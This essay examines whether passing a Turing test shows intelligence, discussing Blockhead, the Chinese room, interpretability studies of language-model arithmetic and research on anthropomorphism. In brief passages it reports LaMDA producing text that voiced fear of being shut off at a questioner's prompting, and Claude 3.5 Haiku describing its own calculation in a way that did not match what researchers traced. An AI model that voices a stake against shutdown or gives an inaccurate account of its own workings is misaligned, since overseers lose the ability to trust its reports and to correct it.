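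Block supports the third premise by appealing to our reaction once we know how the machine works. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers the method stops thinking of Jones as a genius, without having changed what they mean by "intelligent". Shieber gives a conversational version, a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at the same time and passes each interrogator's messages to the other.

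Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no one's intelligence to copy, so copying isn't the whole problem. He says the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he admits that he can't say much more. He thinks he doesn't have to, because we don't need a theory of life to reject a definition that counts paper clips as alive. That is fair for such an extreme case, but it doesn't help us judge a machine that does more than look things up and less than a person does.

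Block doesn't require an intelligent machine to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to work on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His view rules out at least one kind of inner process but doesn't require any particular kind, so it avoids anthropocentric bias.

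A body wouldn't solve the problem either. Harnad's T3 test requires a robot that can match everything people do in the world, and Block argues that a lookup table could run such a robot. Suppose that Martian eyes work like film cameras and pass on pictures made of black and white dots. The number of such pictures is finite, so the number of sequences that could occur in a given time is finite too. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. The robot would then pass T3 by lookup for any fixed period.

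Some critics accept that the machine is unintelligent but deny that we learn this from its processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence. Ignorance of current events isn't enough to show this. The table cannot cover events that happened after its makers finished it, but Block had already pointed out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe would also know nothing of the last twenty-five years. A critic would need to find a question that the table must answer badly and that an isolated but intelligent person would answer well.

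### The size of the table

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post, calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against such tests. But anyone who tries to work out how much the machine would have to memorise soon reaches absurd numbers. Take a single message of 500 characters, about a short paragraph, written with 26 letters and a space. Each of the 500 places can hold any of 27 symbols, so the number of possible messages is

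27⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^(500 × 1.431) ≈ 10⁷¹⁶.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom stored one message, the table would fill about 10⁶³⁶ universes.

Most of those messages are gibberish, which an interrogator is free to type, but excluding them still leaves about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible messages of 500 characters. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts.

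Block did a similar calculation. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long test uses 100, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also described a smaller machine that stores its replies in a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, the tree would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

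### What physics rules out

Shieber uses these numbers to defend the Turing test. He makes a deliberately generous estimate of how much information the universe could store, assuming one bit for every cube of space with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing information in a smaller region would make it collapse into a black hole. After rounding up, he gets 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that covers every plausible conversation of *n* characters needs about 2ⁿ entries, and 2ⁿ exceeds 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670. So no table that fits in the universe could cover every plausible conversation longer than about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

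The result hardly depends on the physical assumptions. A stricter limit, based on the surface area of a region of space, allows about 10¹²⁰ bits and reduces the length to about 400 characters. If Shieber's first figure were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the length would still be only about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of conversation.

| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |
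| Bits the universe can hold, by the surface-area limit | 10¹²⁰ |
| Plausible English messages of 500 characters | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Bits the universe can hold, by Shieber's generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ |
| All strings of 500 characters from 27 symbols | 10⁷¹⁶ |
| Conversations in Block's hour-long test | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

A machine that can handle any conversation of this length therefore isn't using a complete table. But a machine that has handled one conversation may not be able to handle the rest. Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science to draw conclusions about the conversations that didn't take place from those that did. In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim with randomly chosen challenges. A single success could be luck, but the chance of being lucky every time shrinks very fast as the number of challenges grows.

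A machine can be said to have a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. If an interrogator samples *k* of these conversations at random, the probability that a machine without this capacity would reply sensibly in at least 75% of them is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine could store good replies for the sampled conversations on an ordinary disk, but storing them for half of all possible conversations would take more room than the universe has. So if the sample shows that a machine has the general capacity, the machine must produce its replies by some more compact method.

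The weak point is the random sample, because real interrogators don't choose evenly from all possible conversations. Many make small talk, which a machine's makers can prepare for. Shieber notes that an interrogator who chooses each test based on earlier answers can do better than random sampling. By the same reasoning, an unimaginative interrogator does worse. People who only read the transcript learn less than the interrogator did, because they can't rule out that somebody picked the questions to suit the machine.

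### Two ways to add

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the same point with arithmetic, where it is easier to see what the compact method might be. He imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the sum of each.

In one version the room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number on his list to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches an entry with the correct sum, which he copies out. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding, any more than if he had phoned a friend for the answer. But Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. A book with 10²⁰ entries, around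 the limit of what anyone could store when Levesque wrote, would be too short, because the chance of finding a randomly chosen list in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, with four short procedures for using it. One procedure adds a single digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 058, the person looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He keeps the 5 and looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, which gives 06. He keeps the 6 and looks up the 0 with the remaining 0, which gives 00, so the answer is 065. Other procedures repeat this down each column and then from column to column, much as children learn at school.

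Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learnt to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks stand for numbers. Both books involve looking things up, but Book A stores the answers, while Book B stores a method that works for lists nobody has seen before. A real machine that gives correct sums for such lists must contain something more like Book B than Book A.

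### What this reply concedes

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, because a machine like Blockhead is conceivable. Block had said in 1981 that his argument needed only this. The behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single coherent description of an unintelligent machine with the right capacity refutes that account, whether or not anyone could build the machine. Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, so that the whole table could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides. This defeats Block's speculation but doesn't affect his argument about the concept of intelligence.

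The link between behaviour and intelligence is therefore empirical. A long and searching conversation shows that a machine isn't a lookup table, but only because storage in our universe is limited. Anyone who argues this way is using behaviour to learn about a machine's inner workings, and so accepts that the inner workings matter. Block made this point in reply to Dennett, who had proposed to count sensible replies as intelligent as long as the machine produces them without an exponential explosion of search. That condition concerns how the machine works, so Block argued that Dennett had adopted a mild form of psychologism.

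Defenders of the test can make this concession and still treat a pass as evidence, as Moor did, because evidence doesn't need a conceptual guarantee. In the previous section's Bayesian example, Blockhead adds nothing to the false-positive rate, because no such machine can take the test.

Excluding the complete table doesn't prove that a machine is intelligent, though. Shieber says he has answered Block's objection but that another might succeed. Block himself suggested a smaller machine that combines a limited table with a set of conversational tricks. It might use Basic English, which has 850 words, and it wouldn't have to be perfect, since people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to such examples and insists that the table must be exhaustive, not "based on some vaguely imagined set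 of tricks". This is reasonable, because if the tricks together could deal with any topic an interrogator raised, we would need to know what they were before we could call the machine unintelligent.

### Searle's room

The best-known argument that the inner workings matter comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). It attacks what Searle called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes weak AI as the view that computers only simulate thought.

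Searle's example of strong AI was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. The program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that it understood the story.

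Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and they identify symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another the questions, and the symbols he hands back the answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

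For him, the symbols lack meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as a thought can be about hamburgers. Searle holds that a program works only on the form of symbols and that form alone never produces intentionality. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as a kind of machine, and he allows that Martians might think with different chemistry. But he says any thinking machine must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He doesn't identify those powers, which leaves a gap in his account much like the one "richness" leaves in Block's.

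### Searle's answers to his critics

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head. Everything in the system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

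Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that his critics' only reason to believe the Chinese subsystem understands anything is that its answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. If processing information were enough for understanding, he says, his stomach would understand things too.

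Searle is right that good answers can't settle a dispute about whether good answers are enough. But he concludes too quickly that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. A process can take place inside a person who is neither aware of it nor able to report its results. The man's sincere statement that he knows no Chinese is evidence about the part of him that speaks English, and it would settle the matter only if any understanding inside him had to be his.

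According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols could gain meaning if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbol for "hamburger" would then have some connection with hamburgers. Searle notes that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before. He says that a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese either. He pictures a man running the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, where neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

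Searle also considers Turing's reply to Jefferson, that we know other people's minds only from their behaviour. He answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we can tell that they do. He concedes that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with intentionality until we had some reason not to. Learning that it ran on a formal program would, in his view, be such a reason. In Maudlin's fruit argument, too, behaviour counts as evidence until we learn what produced it.

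Levesque attacks Searle's answer to the systems reply. He thinks what you learn by memorising a book depends on the book. If the instructions were a Chinese–English manual with plenty of examples, anyone who memorised them would learn Chinese. The instructions couldn't be a table of answers, because no such table could exist. He believes no possible book would let someone produce fluent Chinese without learning the language. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* presents the addition example as proof that some behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

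The example doesn't refute Searle. The person who memorises Book B can add, and that ability may be all that knowing how to add requires. But Levesque admits that this person needn't connect the marks with numbers or counting. Searle would say this person is like the man in the room, who handles the symbol for "hamburger" correctly without knowing what it means. Levesque has a good argument that wide-ranging success requires a general method, but to refute Searle he would also need to show that nobody could follow a general method for Chinese without learning what the words mean.

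### Intelligence and understanding

Block and Searle are often cited together, but Block denies intelligence to one kind of machine because its processing is too simple, while Searle denies understanding to anything that has only a program, however complicated. Block rejects Searle's general conclusion. He says in a note that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, and that the criterion is whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among our mental states.

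Block went further in one passage, suggesting that a robot might duplicate someone's behaviour by calculating from a theory of that person's psychology and still not think. Shieber found this hard to distinguish from Searle's position, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage went too far.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's target as functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever material plays that role. A functionalist can agree with Block that a lookup table isn't intelligent, because a table doesn't contain states with the right causes and effects, but would have to give up functionalism to agree with Searle. Evidence that a machine uses a compact, general method therefore answers Block's objection but not Searle's, since Searle never said that his rules were a lookup table.

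### Language models between the table and the method

No large language model is Blockhead. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits when stored at 16 bits each. By Shieber's reasoning, a machine of that size could hold replies to every plausible conversation only up to about 41 characters, or eight words. A thousand times more storage would add ten characters. A model that replies sensibly to a long and unusual message must be doing something besides retrieving a stored reply to that message.

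A model might store many common exchanges, stitch together fragments of others, apply rules of thumb that work in most cases, and have a general method for a few tasks. Models certainly store some text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model.

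What an AI was built to do affects what we should conclude when it passes a Turing test. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that was designed to track rats across a city but unexpectedly passes the test. That would be impressive, whereas a system built to pass might be able to do little else. Language models fall somewhere between the two, because their developers don't usually train them to pass the test but do train them on human writing.

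The "stochastic parrot" objection to Chen and colleagues goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper is mostly about the environmental harm done by large models and the biases in their training text. It also describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the choice of words.

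The first part of that description, that a model only recombines text it has observed, resembles Block's complaint, and researchers can test it by looking at how a model produces its answers. The second part, that the model makes no reference to meaning, resembles Searle's. The paper appeared before ChatGPT, when developers trained models mainly to predict text. Developers have since also trained models on images and rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers, so the description no longer covers everything that goes into a model.

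Interpretability research, which studies the internal calculations of neural networks, has made the first charge testable. Three studies from 2025 are especially useful because they all examine addition, Levesque's example.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of several language models that affect their answers to simple sums. They changed the activity of individual units, the network's small calculating elements, and measured the effect on the answer. They found many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make answers that fit it more likely. Together, these units accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models use "a bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a robust algorithm. This is close to Block's bag of tricks,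 except that these tricks came from training rather than from a programmer.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found more order in similar models. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The helix records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as the last digit. The models appear to add by combining rotations, much like adding hours on a clock face. When the researchers replaced internal values with values calculated from the helix, the models largely kept their ability to add. The experiments covered only whole numbers below 100, few enough that the sums could be stored in a table, so they don't show how far the method extends.

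In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model, traced how its parts influenced one another, and checked their account by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the original. For 36 + 59, they found one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. The second path resembles the table of single digits in Book B. Its component for adding 6 and 9 was also active in quite different texts that required adding numbers ending in those digits, so it wasn't a stored answer to one question.

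The Anthropic study found intermediate steps outside arithmetic too. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a representation of Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". A stored link from the question to its answer would not explain that result. But the method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts tested, and its approximation of the model leaves out part of what the original does.

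These results count against the claim that language models merely repeat or splice observed text, at least for the tasks studied. They don't show that a model uses one general method for everything it does, and none of the three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. There is also no agreed measure of Block's "richness", so two people could accept every result and still disagree about whether a bag of heuristics is rich enough. Such experiments can't settle Searle's objection, because he would regard the representation of Texas as one more symbol that the program handles by its form.

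The addition study also shows why an interrogator can't learn how a machine works just by asking it. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The sum was correct, but the explanation did not match the two paths the researchers had traced.

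## The case that the test measures the judge

Block and Searle doubted that good replies reveal what goes on inside a machine. Other critics doubt the judgment of the person reading the replies. An interrogator who takes a hidden machine for a human is reporting an impression, and people very easily get the impression that something has a mind. If that impression comes mostly from the interrogator's own habits, a pass is much better evidence about the interrogator than about the machine.

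### Triangles with motives

The classic evidence comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, by the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944). They made a silent film of about two and a half minutes, with no faces or words, by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move at various speeds around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

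They asked 34 undergraduates to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended by calling the large triangle "he". The others all saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical story, a man plans to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight while she hides in a room.

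Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of people they were. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and half said two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The first group provides the best evidence that people spontaneously see the shapes as people, because Heider and Simmel had already called the shapes persons in their questions to the other two groups.

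The experiment doesn't show that anyone believed a triangle had a mind. One student wrote playfully about "lovers in the two-dimensional world", and Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The viewers supplied the motives, but the shapes' movements affected which ones they supplied. Heider and Simmel traced much of the agreement among viewers to details of the film. For example, viewers treated the small triangle and the disc as a pair because the two often moved together.

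### ELIZA and its users

People had a similar reaction to one of the first conversational programs. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. He named it after Eliza Doolittle, who learns to speak like a lady in *Pygmalion*, because users could gradually improve the program's language too.

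Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program searches each message for keywords, splits the sentence around them and fits some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. From "It seems that you hate me" it can keep "hate" and produce "What makes you think I hate you". Some keywords outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who say "everybody" often have a particular person in mind, so the program asks who. When it finds no keyword, it types something like "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum compared the way it reuses the user's words to a foreigner who understands only the first two words of "I am very unhappy these days" and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

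Weizenbaum's best-known ELIZA script imitated a psychotherapist because that role let the program keep up a conversation without storing facts about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that people credit their partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning ability to keep their sense of being understood, and that "these are the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

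Some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, called this "a striking form of Turing's test", but he gave no figures and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous. He suggested making ELIZA's replies worse in controlled steps to find out when people stop believing they are talking to a human. He also saw a danger in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output.

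In 1966, Weizenbaum wrote that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". Turing had made a similar point in 1948 about a person who has found out the rules a machine follows. But in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. According to the University of St Andrews' summary of the book, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was also shocked that therapists suggested automated therapy and that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

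Weizenbaum concluded that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison 2026). His anecdotes support a weaker claim, because someone may want privacy while typing about her life without believing that the program understands her, just as people keep their diaries private. However, the therapists and the people who thought the language problem was solved were mistaken about what ELIZA could do.

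In a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that neither people nor machines can understand absolutely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. ELIZA was adequate for keeping someone talking, but much less so for anything that required knowledge of the subject.

### When people see minds

People differ in how much they credit machines with minds, and the same person may do so one day and not the next. *On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, proposes three causes of this variation. Its definition of anthropomorphism leaves open whether the attribution is mistaken.

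One cause of anthropomorphism is what the theory calls elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use this knowledge when a thing reminds them of a person. Epley says in Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?* that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. The second cause is effectance motivation, the desire to explain and predict what goes on around us. A human motive is a ready explanation for puzzling behaviour. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for company, and the theory predicts that people who lack social connection will anthropomorphise more.

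A modern chatbot could trigger all three. It writes "I" and may speak aloud, its users rarely know how it produces an answer, and a lonely person can talk to it at any hour. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* reports that in 2023 OpenAI's head of safety wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT's new voice mode about stress. She presumably knew more about the program than Weizenbaum's secretary did about ELIZA. A person can feel heard without thinking that anything heard her, so the theory doesn't make her report a delusion.

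According to *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010), seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether people let it influence them, hold it accountable and think it deserves moral care.

### Names that beg the question

Researchers can encourage the same mistake through the words they choose. Proudfoot (2020) recounts in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that Lord Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers in October 1946 that it was now thought possible to build "an electronic brain". The team working on a computer that Turing had designed had briefed him. Newspapers around the world took up the phrase, and some predicted that machines would reduce people to button-pushers or destroy them. A week later the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* that the term was misleading because it credited the machine with abilities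 it didn't have. Turing introduced the first version of his game two years later, while the argument continued.

Thirty years after Mountbatten's speech, the computer scientist Drew McDermott found the same fault in the programs themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he complained about "wishful mnemonics", naming a piece of code after the ability the programmer hopes it has. A programmer who names his main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to demonstrate, and may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

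The new name doesn't change the code, but because it is neutral, the programmer now has to show that the loop does something that deserves to be called understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the complaint in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and extended it to tests. A high score on a data set called a test of "reading comprehension" is likely to produce headlines about machines that comprehend what they read, whatever the questions require.

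*Wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post, draws a related lesson from Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of his field. When a new technique arrives with a new way of talking about it, people struggle to tell which is the innovation. Some technically valuable techniques look like nothing new, while others mainly offer an attractive story.

McDermott's criticism applies to people who read the code, the paper or the press release, but not to Turing's interrogator, who sees only typed messages and doesn't know the names the programmers chose. The interrogator still has the habits that Heider and Simmel found, so hiding the names solves only part of the problem.

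### Proudfoot's defence of the game

Diane Proudfoot argues in *Anthropomorphism and AI* (2011) that a test based on human impressions has value. She starts from what she calls the forensic problem of anthropomorphism. People, including AI researchers, readily credit machines with minds, so anyone who claims to have demonstrated machine intelligence must rule out the possibility that the observers merely read it into an unintelligent machine. Asking the observers to be honest won't help, because people who anthropomorphise usually mean what they say. The demonstration needs a procedure that counteracts this tendency.

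Proudfoot argues that Turing's game is such a procedure. The interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify it, so being too generous leads to failure. The other player, a human included for comparison, benefits from the same generosity. The interrogator's readiness to see minds is therefore much less likely to explain a machine's success in the game than its success in charming visitors at a demonstration.

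The value of the comparison can be shown with a simple model. Suppose the interrogator gives each player a score for how human it seems, *m* for the machine and *h* for the human, and that a generous interrogator adds the same amount, *b*, to every score. In a two-party test, the interrogator says "human" when a score is above some threshold, *t*. The machine passes if

m + b > t,

so generosity alone can be enough. In a three-party test, the interrogator picks the player with the higher score, and the machine wins if

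m + b > h + b, which is the same as m > h.

The generosity cancels out. The table uses invented scores of 5 for the machine and 7 for the human, with a threshold of 6.

| Interrogator | Machine's score | Human's score | Two-party verdicts | Three-party verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (b = 0) | 5 | 7 | Both correct | Correct |
| Generous (b = 2) | 7 | 9 | Machine mistaken for a human | Correct |
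| Suspicious (b = −2) | 3 | 5 | Human mistaken for a machine | Correct |

The suspicious interrogator makes the same mistake as the judges at Dartmouth in 2000. Suspicion without a comparison replaces one bias with another.

In the model, the bias cancels only if it is the same for both players. Interrogators may judge a machine more generously than a tired human volunteer if it flatters them, asks friendly questions or makes endearing typing errors, which gives it an advantage unrelated to intelligence. Experimenters can estimate the effect of such tricks by entering a simple program as a baseline, as recent experiments have done with ELIZA. Proudfoot's defence therefore works against a general tendency to see minds everywhere, but it is weaker against a machine designed to exploit that tendency better than people do.

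### Intelligence as a response

Proudfoot also argues from the game's design that Turing intended it to test the interrogator's response. If Turing had been a behaviourist who wanted to measure performance, he could have given the machine a series of tasks, with no reason to include deception or a human contestant. And if the test measured the machine's behaviour, the interrogator's mistake would be poor evidence of it, because the interrogator might be gullible or the programmer lucky. Turing had written in his 1948 report that playing chess against a paper machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

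She also rejects Moor's reading that a pass is evidence about inner processes. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman said that the test didn't allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. Turing agreed, and added that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. This exchange supports her account of Turing's intentions, but others can still treat a pass as evidence.

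On Proudfoot's account, intelligence is a response-dependent concept, like colour. A philosopher might say that something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Her first statement of Turing's view replaces the normal people with an average interrogator and the normal light with an unrestricted game. She adds that this statement is not quite complete, because Turing was interested in machines that could exist in the real world.

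The comparison with colour explains how someone can be wrong about intelligence even if intelligence depends on our responses. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, but that doesn't make it red, because the lamp isn't normal light. Similarly, when someone confides in ELIZA, their response doesn't count because they aren't playing the imitation game. The game's conditions distinguish responses that count from mere anthropomorphism.

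Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but disagrees about how. He thinks her analysis commits her to a "transparency" model, on which our responses reveal what intelligence is. He attributes to Turing a "reference-fixing" model, on which our responses pick out the property we are talking about without revealing everything about it. This matters for Block's objection because, if responses only pick out intelligence, there may be more to discover about it, perhaps including how a machine works.

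Proudfoot's account has an awkward consequence because average interrogators change over time. People who have used chatbots for years may recognise habits of phrasing that nobody would have noticed in 2020. The same unchanged machine could then appear intelligent to the average interrogator of one decade and not to that of the next. Colour doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Turing might have accepted the consequence, given his remarks of 1948, but someone who wants to know whether the machine itself can think has a reason to look for another kind of evidence.

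### Outside the game

Most conversations with machines differ from Turing's game. A user who asks a chatbot for advice knows that it is a machine, isn't trying to catch it out and has no hidden human to compare it with. Weizenbaum's users, even those who thought they were typing to a person, were in a similar position because they had no reason to be suspicious. ELIZA's success with them shows that people need little encouragement to see understanding, but not that ELIZA could win the three-party game.

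In the best-known case from just before ChatGPT, *The Washington Post* reported in June 2022 that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's conversational language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. He had been testing it for discriminatory or hateful language. He published a transcript in which LaMDA produced text claiming to be a person and describing a deep fear of being turned off. Google said that its reviewers had examined his claims and that the evidence did not support them. The company placed him on leave and dismissed him in July.

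Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, so he can't have mistaken it for a human. He and a collaborator assembled the transcript from several sessions and edited some of their own questions for readability. Early in the transcript, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. A language model trained on human dialogue is likely to continue a conversation in the direction its partner has set.

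The *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, also asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it answered that it did not. Lemoine said she had never treated it like one, so it had answered like the robot she wanted. But if LaMDA's description of itself depended on what the questioner seemed to want, both his transcript and her exchange were weak evidence of what LaMDA was. Neither conversation proves that LaMDA felt nothing. Turing's game wouldn't have settled whether it did, since he offered the game as a criterion for thinking and set consciousness aside.

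Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, surveyed 300 US adults and found that about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often tended to attribute more consciousness to it. The two-thirds figure includes people who thought the possibility slight, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds believed ChatGPT was conscious. The link with use doesn't show that use causes belief, because people who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more.

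In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tracked 14 behaviours that can produce this impression, including expressions of empathy and use of the first person. In simulated conversations, several leading models behaved much alike, and most of the behaviours first appeared after several exchanges. In a separate study with 1,101 people, these behaviours predicted how humanlike the participants found a chatbot. The participants were responding to real features of the text, as Heider and Simmel's viewers were responding to real movements. But developers can increase or reduce expressions of empathy without making the model any better at reasoning, so the impression is a poor guide to intelligence.

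### When talk of beliefs is justified

Daniel Dennett considered attributing minds to things a method, and often a good one, whereas the critics discussed so far have treated it as a bias. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

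Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. A player can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. Predicting the move from its circuits would be hopeless, and even its program is too complicated to follow by hand during a game. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by making such assumptions has beliefs in the full sense, and no further fact could show otherwise. He was willing to attribute beliefs even to a thermostat, though very few and very simple ones.

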